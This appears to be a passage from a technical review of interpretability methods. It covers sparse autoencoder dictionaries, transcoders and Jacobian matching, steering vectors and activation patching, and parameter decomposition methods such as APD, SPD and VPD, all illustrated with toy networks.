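Each neuron now connects to exactly one entry because it reads along a direction perpendicular to the one that stores the other neuron's value. Garg and colleagues illustrate the same arrangement with "cat" and "happy" features, and stress that the directions for reading and storing a feature need not match. Nothing in the four activation vectors suggests this dictionary, but anyone who knows the neurons' weights can calculate it.

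The two-neuron case therefore shows only that the familiar dictionaries conflict, and another dictionary could still work. Adding a third neuron that computes ReLU(y) rules out that possibility, because a plane has room for only two independent readings. The animal network rules it out too, since it has 1,050 readings in fifty dimensions. Sparsity, which makes superposition workable, does not help here because the attributes are active for every animal and always overlap with the animal directions.

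### What a uniqueness theorem says about the animals

The best mathematical support for a single dictionary comes from a recent theorem by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that some dictionary reproduces a network's activations exactly with at most K features active at a time, that its directions differ enough for the activations to determine the feature values, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features at varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no exact dictionary of the same kind can use fewer than K active features on every input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K on some inputs. Earlier uniqueness results, such as Hillar and Sommer's, compared only dictionaries of equal size and sparsity.

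When animals appear one at a time, the animal dictionary is more efficient under this theorem because only one of its 1,000 entries needs to be active. The attribute dictionary has only 50 entries but may need all of them at once, yet the attribute circuits still use it. A search for the sparsest code could therefore recover the animals perfectly without including an entry for "size".

Peng and colleagues also tested their theory on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry SAEs had a close match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. The largest SAEs also represented general and specific concepts together, such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns".

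These results are good evidence that SAE features are less arbitrary than critics often suggest. They do not bear on the animal example, because the vectors there are the embedding models' final outputs and no later layer uses them.

### Whether an elephant needs its own label

Critics of the animal example say that it contains no elephant feature. They argue that if the elephant direction is just a sum of attributes, the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is a name for a common combination of them. They compare "elephant" to the composed features that SAEs learn, such as "red triangle" in *Tree SAE* (2026). On this view, a network with a true elephant feature would have a separate direction meaning "this is an elephant", whatever the animal's size or colour.

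The proponent concedes that the network cannot represent an elephant without also representing attributes. But circuits depend on some combinations of attributes and not others, and a description based only on attributes doesn't show which. As in the dispute over SAEs, the critics' reasoning would equally support describing the network by its original neurons.

An identity that Peng and colleagues use for hierarchical features shows what a label would change. When feature j occurs only together with feature i,

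zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

where z is a feature's value, a is its direction and λ is any number. The identity moves part of feature j's direction into feature i's value without changing the sum. Let j be "elephant", i be "size" and λ be the elephant's own size value. The size entry now has the full value that the size circuit reads, and the elephant direction has lost its size component. Repeating this for all fifty attributes gives every attribute its full value but leaves the elephant direction with length zero. If the elephant also had a label, the label would remain.

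In reply to the critics, the proponent offers a version with 100 dimensions. Fifty hold the attributes, and the other fifty hold a random vector for each animal that could serve as its label. The proponent expects any dictionary to have the same problem, but that is true only if the animal circuits read the attributes as well as the labels. A dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes reproduces every vector in this network with all values at full strength. If the elephant circuit reads only the elephant label, it needs one main connection, as does the size circuit.

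Training might still favour circuits that read both parts. Suppose the label and the attributes each contribute half of an animal's squared length. A circuit that reads the whole 100-dimensional direction picks up a typical false signal of 1/√100, or 0.10, from another animal, while a circuit that reads only the 50-dimensional label picks up 0.14. Reading both parts is therefore more reliable as long as elephants nearly always have their usual attributes. Similarly, one critic allowed that if a pink elephant never appeared in training, a circuit meant to detect elephants might instead detect "elephant and grey", because nothing in training would have corrected it.

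### Tiny elephants

Critics also doubted that a network without labels could represent a tiny elephant, since being large is part of what defines its elephant direction. The proponent answered that the network can add the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. If "tiny" is the opposite of "size" and the elephant's size value is 0.14, the elephant circuit reads 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. A circuit for tiny things also reads 0.86, so both could still respond. But 0.14 may be too low, because elephants are unusually large. With a size value of 0.4, both readings would fall to 0.6.

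The network could also store a separate species that looks like a tiny elephant. If its attributes match the elephant's except that its size value is −0.14 instead of 0.14, the dot product of the two directions is 0.96. The elephant circuit would respond more strongly to this species than to "elephant plus tiny". To store different facts about the species, the network would need other attributes that set it apart, or a circuit with a very precise threshold.

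Changing several attributes weakens the elephant signal further. Seven full-strength attributes that each oppose the elephant direction by 0.14 would nearly cancel it. The proponent points out that random feature directions have a similar limit of about √50, or seven, active features. Garg and colleagues' results support the general pattern. Recovering every feature with dot products requires the number of dimensions to grow roughly with the square of the number of active features, whereas an unrestricted decoder needs only roughly linear growth. Adding a bias and an activation function to each dot product does not help much.

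Without labels, the network's one absolute limit is that no later circuit can distinguish a rabbit from an elephant if they have identical values for all fifty attributes, because their activation vectors are the same. The critics are right that labels would remove this limit. Whether it matters depends on how often the network has to represent animals with attributes that don't fit them.

### Teaching the network a new fact

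One critic raised the case of fine-tuning, or training a finished network further on new data. Suppose the network learns from the new data whether an animal's name scores highly in Scrabble, and adds a direction for this property. Old circuits, such as one storing the fact that elephants fear mice, would still read the old combination of attributes. New circuits might read that combination plus the Scrabble direction. If the network had an elephant label, both old and new circuits could read it, and an analyst could say they used the same elephant variable.

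The proponent replied that fine-tuning can also shift a label slightly, for example to reduce its overlap with newly learned features. Old circuits would then read one elephant direction and new circuits another, even in a network with labels. A good analysis would report two closely related variables in either case.

Comparing the old and new elephant directions would be a weak test for a label. If the new property adds a component of 0.14 to the old direction, the cosine similarity between the two is still 0.99. Even identical directions would not prove there is a label, because a new circuit could read the old combination of attributes without using the Scrabble direction.

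A stronger test would remove all the attribute directions, including the new one, from the activation vector. If the network can still recall both old and new facts about elephants, the old and new circuits probably share something beyond the attributes. If it loses both, the circuits depended on the attributes. The participants discussed fine-tuning only as a thought experiment.

### Mixing animals and attributes

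Another suggestion was to use whichever dictionary entries give the shortest description of each input. An ordinary rabbit would need only "rabbit". An unusually cute one could be "rabbit plus 0.2 cute", which is much shorter than a list of fifty attributes or a sum of several cute animals.

This keeps the description of the activation vector short, but the description still doesn't show what each circuit reads. If a rabbit's usual cuteness value is 0.14, the cuteness circuit reads 0.34 for the unusually cute rabbit, not the 0.2 in the description. For the ordinary rabbit it reads 0.14, although the shortest description leaves out cuteness.

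A short description of the computation could instead list the circuits in use and the value each one reads. Those values would not have to add up to the activation vector. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) seek such a description by splitting the weights into simple components and using as few as possible on each input.

### Which claims an experiment could test

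Some of this dispute is about words. If everyone agrees on which directions the circuits read, no experiment can decide whether attributes should be called the basic units. An experiment also can't show that the shortest description is the right standard. But the two accounts of how the network represents an elephant make different predictions.

| Test | Elephant is only its attributes | Circuits read a separate elephant label |
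| --- | --- | --- |
| Give an elephant and a rabbit the same fifty attribute values | The network cannot tell them apart | It still recalls different facts about them |
| Remove the attribute directions | It loses facts about elephants | It keeps them |
| Add "tiny" to an elephant | The elephant reading changes by about 0.14 | The reading hardly changes |
| Teach a new fact, then remove the attribute directions | It loses both old and new facts | It keeps both |

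A circuit that reads both a label and the attributes would give results in between. If the predictions in the second column were correct, researchers would still have to show that other circuits in the same layer read the attributes separately, because the counterexample requires some circuits that read the label and others that read the attributes.

The proponent guesses that such layers are very common in language models because there is little reason for their many circuits to share one set of directions. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* offers some indirect support, using patterns such as the circle of weekdays to argue that the positions of feature directions probably matter for computation. The animal example requires an orderly arrangement of directions, but such an arrangement does not show that different circuits read it in incompatible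 ways.

The case rests on a constructed example, because none of the published toy networks with known mechanisms discussed here was trained to combine whole-object and attribute readers. The networks on which SAEs learned diagonals had to output each original feature separately, so no output required the combinations. Braun and colleagues tested their method on three toy networks, which stored features in superposition or computed many separate functions with too few neurons. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used four networks with known subnetworks that copied their inputs, multiplied them by a matrix or squared them.

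A suitable network shouldn't be hard to build. An experimenter could pass 1,000 animals with known attributes through a 50-dimensional layer and require the network to output both arbitrary facts about each animal, which can't be predicted from any single attribute, and simple judgements about size or furriness. Some inputs should contain attributes without animals, such as the size of a house, so that the attributes are also useful on their own. The hand-picked neurons already show that one layer can support both kinds of reading. The experiment would test whether training produces this arrangement when the network could also give each animal a label.

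## Whether matching activations and outputs identifies the mechanism

A transcoder can predict a layer's outputs almost perfectly and still compute them by different steps than the layer does. Olah built a toy model in which this happens and the correct steps are known. So although transcoders have to predict what a layer computes and not just rebuild its activations, accurate prediction isn't enough to choose between the competing accounts.

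### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah tested whether a transcoder would find the ReLUs in a target network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). Elhage and colleagues gave the same task to networks with too few neurons, but Olah's target has enough, with two for each entry. In his data, each entry was either zero or, with a fixed probability, a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered the target's ReLUs almost exactly.

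Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the transcoder's training data. The target did not change, but the transcoder learned a new feature that adds

p × ReLU(λp · x − b)

to the output, where training sets the constants λ and b. It activates on p and outputs p. Networks that memorise their training examples contain such datapoint features too, and a transcoder should then report them. This target has no part that responds to p in particular, so the feature reflects the transcoder's training data and not the target's computation.

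The transcoder still had features for the first three entries, but it had rotated them so that they no longer activated on p. Hand-picked weights show how this can work. The datapoint feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds its value to all three outputs. The feature for positive x₁ is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with matching features for positive x₂ and x₃. The features for negative values are unchanged. The table gives the first three outputs.

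| First three inputs | Target | Transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.6, 0.6) |

The transcoder is exact at p but inaccurate near it. The errors in the second and third rows would hardly affect its average error on the training data. If each entry is independently non-zero on 5% of ordinary inputs, the first three are all non-zero on only about one input in 8,000.

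The transcoder makes these errors because its training penalises active features. On p, the faithful solution has three active features and the memorising solution has one. Suppose each active feature adds a penalty of s to the loss, and p makes up a fraction r of the data. The datapoint feature then reduces the loss by 2s each time p appears, or 2rs on average. It also causes errors on other inputs, as in the last row of the table, and the average loss these add hardly depends on r while r is small. Memorising p lowers the total loss once 2rs exceeds this added loss, so the product of repetition and sparsity pressure matters more than either alone. Olah varied both and found that their product controlled whether datapoint features formed.

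Olah detected them by comparing how well a feature's output explains all of p with how well it explains any one of p's three entries. A feature that outputs all of p scores √3 − 1, or 0.73, and one that outputs only the first entry scores zero. Olah could use this score only because he knew which input he had repeated.

### Comparing Jacobians

A more general check uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. At p, the first three rows and columns are:

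| | Target: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The target's Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input. If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.9, the target lowers y₁ to 0.9 and does not change the other outputs. The transcoder lowers all three to 0.9 because the outputs share one feature.

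Comparing the weights directly would be less useful, because different weights can produce the same layer function. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what the layer does, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. The Jacobian also stays the same under both changes. In a ReLU layer, it is a sum with one term for each active neuron, and each term combines that neuron's input and output weights. The Jacobian therefore also reflects which neurons are active together.

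Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians. At p it equals 6 for the hand-picked weights, although the output error there is zero. Computing full Jacobians takes a lot of computation, so Olah multiplied both by random vectors and compared the results. This gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. With this penalty the transcoder no longer learned the datapoint feature, though its features for the first three entries remained slightly rotated.

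A transcoder can pass this test without reproducing the mechanism, by using features with small values and steep slopes. These can correct the Jacobian while adding little to a penalty based on feature values. For example, ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99) is only 0.01 at x₁ = 1, but its slope there is 100. Olah reduced the problem with a penalty that levels off as values grow, which brings it closer to counting active features. He also suggested penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

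Superposition is a reason not to make a transcoder match a layer's Jacobian exactly. Suppose the layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern of response, which belongs to the feature, and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that copied all ten patterns would be modelling interference. He therefore favours a closer match, but not a perfect one. He described all of these results as preliminary.

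### Larger layers with known parts

The absolute-value target is unusually simple. In the larger network in *Sparse Transformer*, the transcoder's output error was 1% on a normalised scale, but the cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones averaged 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report a similar gap for networks of the same design. They took a layer with 10,240 neurons from the language model Gemma 3 4B and trained new layers of the same type to reproduce its output. They counted an original neuron as recovered if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single new neuron.

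| Neurons in the new layer | Original neurons recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The largest new layer explained 97.7% of the variance, although more than a quarter of the original neurons had no close match. The smallest could have recovered at most 12.5% of the neurons, but it recovered fewer than 1% while still explaining about 85% of the variance.

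One of the original neurons activates on opening parentheses. No single neuron in the 2,560-neuron layer matched it. Instead, several neurons for other punctuation, including one for em dashes, together pushed the output in roughly the right direction at the right times.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared a transcoder's Jacobian with that of the Gemma layer it was meant to replace, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely matched individual neurons. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. They note that the comparison covers only small changes to the input. They also had no independent list of the features that the model uses.

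They also found that the replacement that best predicts a layer's output can differ from the one that best preserves the model's behaviour. One replacement kept only the most active neurons and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. It predicted the layer's output less accurately than transcoders, but kept the model's final predictions closer to the original model's. The comparison somewhat favours this replacement, because the researchers trained the linear map partly on those final predictions.

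Larger transcoders may not solve the problem. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues ran preliminary tests on an 18-layer language model and found that the Jacobians seemed to become less similar as transcoders grew. Each active feature contributes one pattern of response, so a transcoder with 50 active features has at most 50 independent patterns, while the original layer may have many more. They also describe transcoders that represented addition with lookup-table features, such as one for sums like 6 + 9 whose last digit is 5. These features are accurate but miss any simpler rule the model might use for all sums. Replacing the features with small matrices that switch on for certain inputs gave more similar Jacobians at the same L0.

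### When two steps become one

One safeguard of per-layer transcoders is that each must reproduce the output of its own layer, so the replacement cannot diverge far from the original before it must match again at the next layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm.

Cross-layer transcoders weaken this safeguard. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design avoids counting a feature repeatedly when several layers only strengthen it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that it can also hide a real intermediate step.

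The researchers chose the weights of a two-layer network by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and its answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, and then i is 1. Otherwise i is 0.

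The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder kept the two steps, and its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each recognised one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four recognised pairs whose members were equal.

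A circuit diagram based on this transcoder would show a, b, c and d determining i directly, with no role for e, f, g and h. That is wrong, because cutting the connection between the real network's layers stops it from computing the answer.

The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. In one common version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers adds √2, or about 1.41, to the penalty, whereas two separate features would add 2. The researchers suggested penalizing each layer's vector separately. A commenter who had tried this on a larger language model saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

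A lookup table for sixteen inputs is unusually small, and the researchers acknowledge that shortcuts may be impractical for larger problems. Their evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had roughly similar numbers across layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two other cross-layer transcoders and found that the features writing mostly to later layers tended to match the models' neurons least.

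The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. Where the model predicts "sell", the per-layer version showed general features for present-tense verbs combining with features for words about selling. The cross-layer version looked more like a table of memorised text. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This suggests that the model uses the verb features, but nobody knows the full circuit, so the cross-layer account could still be right about some of the recitation.

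### Testing with unfamiliar inputs

One commenter proposed a simple test for the Boolean network: give it values other than 1 and −1 and see whether the cross-layer transcoder still predicts its output. Such inputs would expose many shortcuts, but not all of them. The following single-step formula also gives the right answer on all 16 original inputs:

i′ = the sum of ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3) over the four choices of sign

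| Input (a, b, c, d) | Network | Single-step formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, −1, 1, −1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The formula agrees with the network whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1. In that range neither pair can contribute more than 1 to the network's sum, so the output is positive only if both pairs contribute, and the two calculations then reduce to the same expression. Comparing the Jacobians from inputs to output within this range would not distinguish them, because functions that agree throughout it also have the same slopes. The test needs inputs outside the range, as in the last row. The trained lookup table could fail within the range, but a replacement that passed every test there could still be missing a step.

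An intervention between the layers separates them on an ordinary input. If we set e to 1 by hand on the input (1, 1, 1, −1), where a and b are equal and the answer is false, the network outputs 1 because its second layer uses e. The single-step formula still gives 0 because it uses only the original inputs.

The commenter said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two algorithms can give the same output for every input but use different steps, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Both standards are reasonable, for different purposes. The single-step formula is enough to forecast the network's answers between −1 and 1, but anyone who wants to monitor or change e needs to know that the network uses it.

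### What steering can show

In steering, a common intervention on language models, researchers add a direction to the activation vector while the model runs and check whether its output changes as expected. They often obtain the direction by subtracting the average activations for one kind of input from those for another. The main argument for steering is that a linear probe may detect information that a model never uses, so a claim that the model uses a direction needs evidence that changing that direction affects the output. *Line of Sight* (2025) makes this argument and applies steering to models that describe images.

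Testing whether a feature affects a model's output can reveal that a probe has found something irrelevant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a pretrained model in which a probe could read the moral framing of a text, although that information had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Defenders of activation-based methods argue that steering, or removing a direction and observing the effect, is usually enough to show whether a model uses a feature. They add that even an imperfect test helps researchers compare ways of finding features.

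Critics accept that steering shows a direction has effects, but doubt that it can distinguish the variable the network uses from a nearby direction. For example, the three-neuron approximation of x² has output h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃, so adding (1, 2, 2) to the activations raises the output by 9. Adding (0, 0, 4.5) also raises it by 9, although the two directions are 48 degrees apart.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this argument. If the Jacobian from a layer to the output sends some direction to zero, adding any amount of that direction to a steering vector doesn't change its effect, at least for small interventions, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent. One can still remove the part that has no effect if one knows the Jacobian, but not from the outputs alone.

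They tested the idea on two language models and five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding random perpendicular directions to the steering vectors made little difference to the traits. The average effect sizes were 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. In another test, with 50 random directions per trait, the averages for sentiment in both models and politeness in one were between 0.24 and 0.29, so some of the directions probably did matter.

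In one comparison, Venkatesh and Kurapath used different methods to derive two steering vectors for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. But two vectors would also seem equivalent if neither had much effect, so the comparison supports their conclusion only if steering clearly changed sentiment. The null-space argument does not depend on this result.

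A three-unit network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that an intervention can succeed through a route the network never normally uses. For an input x, the hidden vector and output are:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal from x to the output. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

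Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter wants the output for an input of 3. Activation patching replaces part of the hidden vector with the corresponding part from a run on input 3. Replacing the third unit gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is again 3. This second patch uses the change in the irrelevant first unit to switch on the dormant second unit, whereas the first patch uses the pathway that carries the signal.

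The hidden values show the problem, because the second unit is 1 after the second patch but always 0 on real inputs. Replacing the whole hidden vector with the one for an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3), so that unit stays at 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* therefore treats the effect of the second patch as one the network does not produce itself. Researchers can look for similar warning signs in a language model by checking whether an intervention creates activations that ordinary inputs never produce, or has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation vector.

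*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results on artificial data with known features in superposition. The direction researchers recovered from the activations was usually closer to the true one when activations for the two kinds of example were well separated. In language models, the same separation predicted how well steering worked. But these are correlations, and a direction can steer well without being exactly the one the network uses.

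*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a successful steering direction a control handle, and requires more evidence before calling it a variable in the model's computation. The direction should work on other kinds of input, affect the intended concept without changing unrelated ones, and combine correctly with other interventions. The Boolean network can illustrate the last requirement. When a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. If e is a real intermediate variable, setting it to 1 on these inputs should make the answer true when c and d differ, but not when they are equal. An experimenter who tested only inputs where c and d differ could mistake e for the final answer.

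## Whether the weights can decide

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs with features the layer does not have, partly because its weights need not be related to the layer's own. Parameter decomposition instead splits a network's weights into parts that must add up to the original weights, so an analyst who adds a spurious part has to cancel it in the other parts.

A method like this is needed because overlapping features make weights hard to read directly. In the pentagon network with hand-picked weights, the weights connect every feature to every output, but when one feature alone is fully active, only the connection to its own output has any effect. Its other four connections are side effects of storing five features in a plane. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, call these interference weights. According to another article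 in the series, a weight's effect on the loss in one toy model predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the model was trained to implement. Parameter decomposition also evaluates weights by their effects.

### What counts as a part

Braun and colleagues treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components are meant to have three properties. They must add up to θ, which is stricter than reproducing the network's outputs. On any one input, a few of them should be enough to reproduce what the network does. Each should also be simple, here meaning that it spans few layers and its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one is the simplest kind, because it depends on only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction.

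These demands come from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest adequate description of the data. According to Apollo Research, where Braun and colleagues developed the method, it aims for a short total description, for each input, of the components that affect the output. Braun and colleagues use the summed rank of those components as a proxy for length.

In the pentagon, if we keep W whole, the description has rank 2 whenever any feature is active. If we split W into its five columns, each part has rank 1 and is needed only when its own feature is active. With each feature active on 5% of inputs, the total rank of the parts in use averages 0.45 for the whole matrix and 0.25 for the columns. The whole matrix has the lower average once each feature is active on more than about 35% of inputs. The same criterion can therefore favour many sparse parts or one dense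 part, depending on the data.

But the sum requirement leaves a loophole. Suppose a layer copies its two inputs, so its weight matrix is the identity I. Let D be the matrix with ½ in all four places. An analyst could write

I = I + D − D

and treat I, D and −D as three components. On the input (1, 1), D alone gives the correct output, (1, 1). The description of that input now needs only rank 1 instead of the identity's rank 2, but D is just a memorised input, much like the datapoint feature that Olah's transcoder learned.

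We can close the loophole by requiring that the unused components be removable in any combination. On (1, 1), removing I and −D together causes no error, but removing only I leaves D and −D, which cancel and give (0, 0), and removing only −D gives (2, 2). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this requirement as its working definition of mechanistic faithfulness, under which every subset that includes the necessary components must be enough to produce the output.

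### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun and colleagues published the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. It starts with arbitrary components and trains them with three losses. One of these, the faithfulness loss, is the mean squared difference between the components' sum and the original weights.

For the minimality loss, APD runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps only the largest contributors and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. The experimenter chooses in advance the average number of components to keep per input across a batch. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also required some hidden activations to match, because components could otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

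The simplicity loss sums λᵖ over the singular values λ of the active components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values, so this penalty favours low rank. It also favours small weights.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the ReLU output model with five features in two dimensions. Each expected component is a copy of W with all but one column set to zero. These components add up to W, have rank 1, and do almost nothing unless their feature is active. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition could not find them, because they return at most two components for a matrix with two rows. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but the components were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too short. The five-feature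 version was brittle and worked only after the researchers changed how they calculated the contributions.

Braun and colleagues then built a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. They called this compressed computation. The network's inputs were 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and it had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. A fixed random matrix mapped the inputs to 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplied the xᵢ term, so the layer's 50 neurons had to compute the 100 ReLUs.

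APD returned a component for each function, usually spread over several neurons. The researchers tested these components by repeatedly removing a random half of them. The error rose sharply when they removed components for the active inputs, but only slightly otherwise. Some components also helped compute another function. When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, APD again found one component per function, though less cleanly.

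### Random removals

APD takes a lot of compute because each component is as large as the whole network. It also depends heavily on guessing how many components an input needs, and on gradient estimates that can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems with a method called SPD.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, of which there can be more than the matrix has rows or columns. For each subcomponent, a small auxiliary network predicts its causal importance g on the current input, from 0 for "removable" to 1 for "necessary". SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

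m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Training requires the masked network to reproduce the original output while a penalty pushes every g towards zero.

Random masks test many combinations of partial removals. In the identity example, let s be the mask on I and t the mask on −D. On the input (1, 1), the output is (1 + s − t) times the input, which is right only if s = t. Independent random masks are almost never equal, so training would discourage this decomposition.

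On the ReLU output model, SPD recovered the expected parts better than APD did. The length ratio in the table is the recovered column's length divided by the true column's length.

| Network | APD similarity | APD length ratio | SPD similarity | SPD length ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

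The lengths improved because SPD penalises the predicted importance of a subcomponent and not the size of its weights.

A harder test inserted an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ. An activation-based method could describe the identity step with one feature for each of the five directions, or with many more. APD failed on this network. SPD used two subcomponents, the minimum for a matrix of rank 2. Both were necessary on almost every input, so an analyst would group them into one component. A layer that rotates a plane should likewise count as one component of rank 2.

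SPD does not group the subcomponents itself. The researchers already knew which subcomponents belonged together in the toy networks, but they acknowledge that an ordinary network would need a clustering method.

The two methods decomposed the compressed computation network differently. Both split the weights entering the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the weights leaving the neurons into about 100 parts, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that acted together as a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's split of the output weights was wrong because its setting for the number of active components was badly chosen, but they say they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect. There was therefore no agreed ground truth for the network's output weights, even though researchers were using it to test whether methods recover known mechanisms.

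The case for SPD's answer is that it reproduced the network's computation more cleanly and agreed better with theoretical work that was unpublished at the time. SPD's answer also depends on how strongly it penalizes importance. When the penalty was too strong, SPD too split the output weights into roughly one part per function, but the reconstruction error rose, which gave the researchers a reason to reject that setting.

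A critic thought we learn little from these results. One hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so rank-one parts can read each input without interference from the others. The critic found it more interesting how 50 neurons return information about 100 functions, but SPD keeps those weights as a single component. One of SPD's developers replied that he would expect a single shared map there, because separate output circuits for each function would add a lot of noise.

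### Adversarial removals

Random masks may rarely produce the most damaging combination. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore also searches for it. It adjusts the masks of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, using gradients to maximize the output error, then trains the decomposition to withstand those masks. VPD also treats any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights as an extra component, which must always be removable.

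Its other main change concerns simplicity. Suppose two mechanisms read different directions, v₁ and v₂, and write to the same direction, u. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which also has rank 1. If the network never needs both on the same input, SPD has no reason to separate them. In one hand-built network, 64 circuits share layers of width 21, and each group of eight could merge into one rank-one matrix in this way.

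VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. If a subcomponent is fully necessary n times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). A merged subcomponent used 200 times has a penalty of 1,530 units, whereas two separate ones used 100 times each have a total penalty of 1,332. Splitting a genuine mechanism in half would not lower the penalty, because both halves would be necessary every time.

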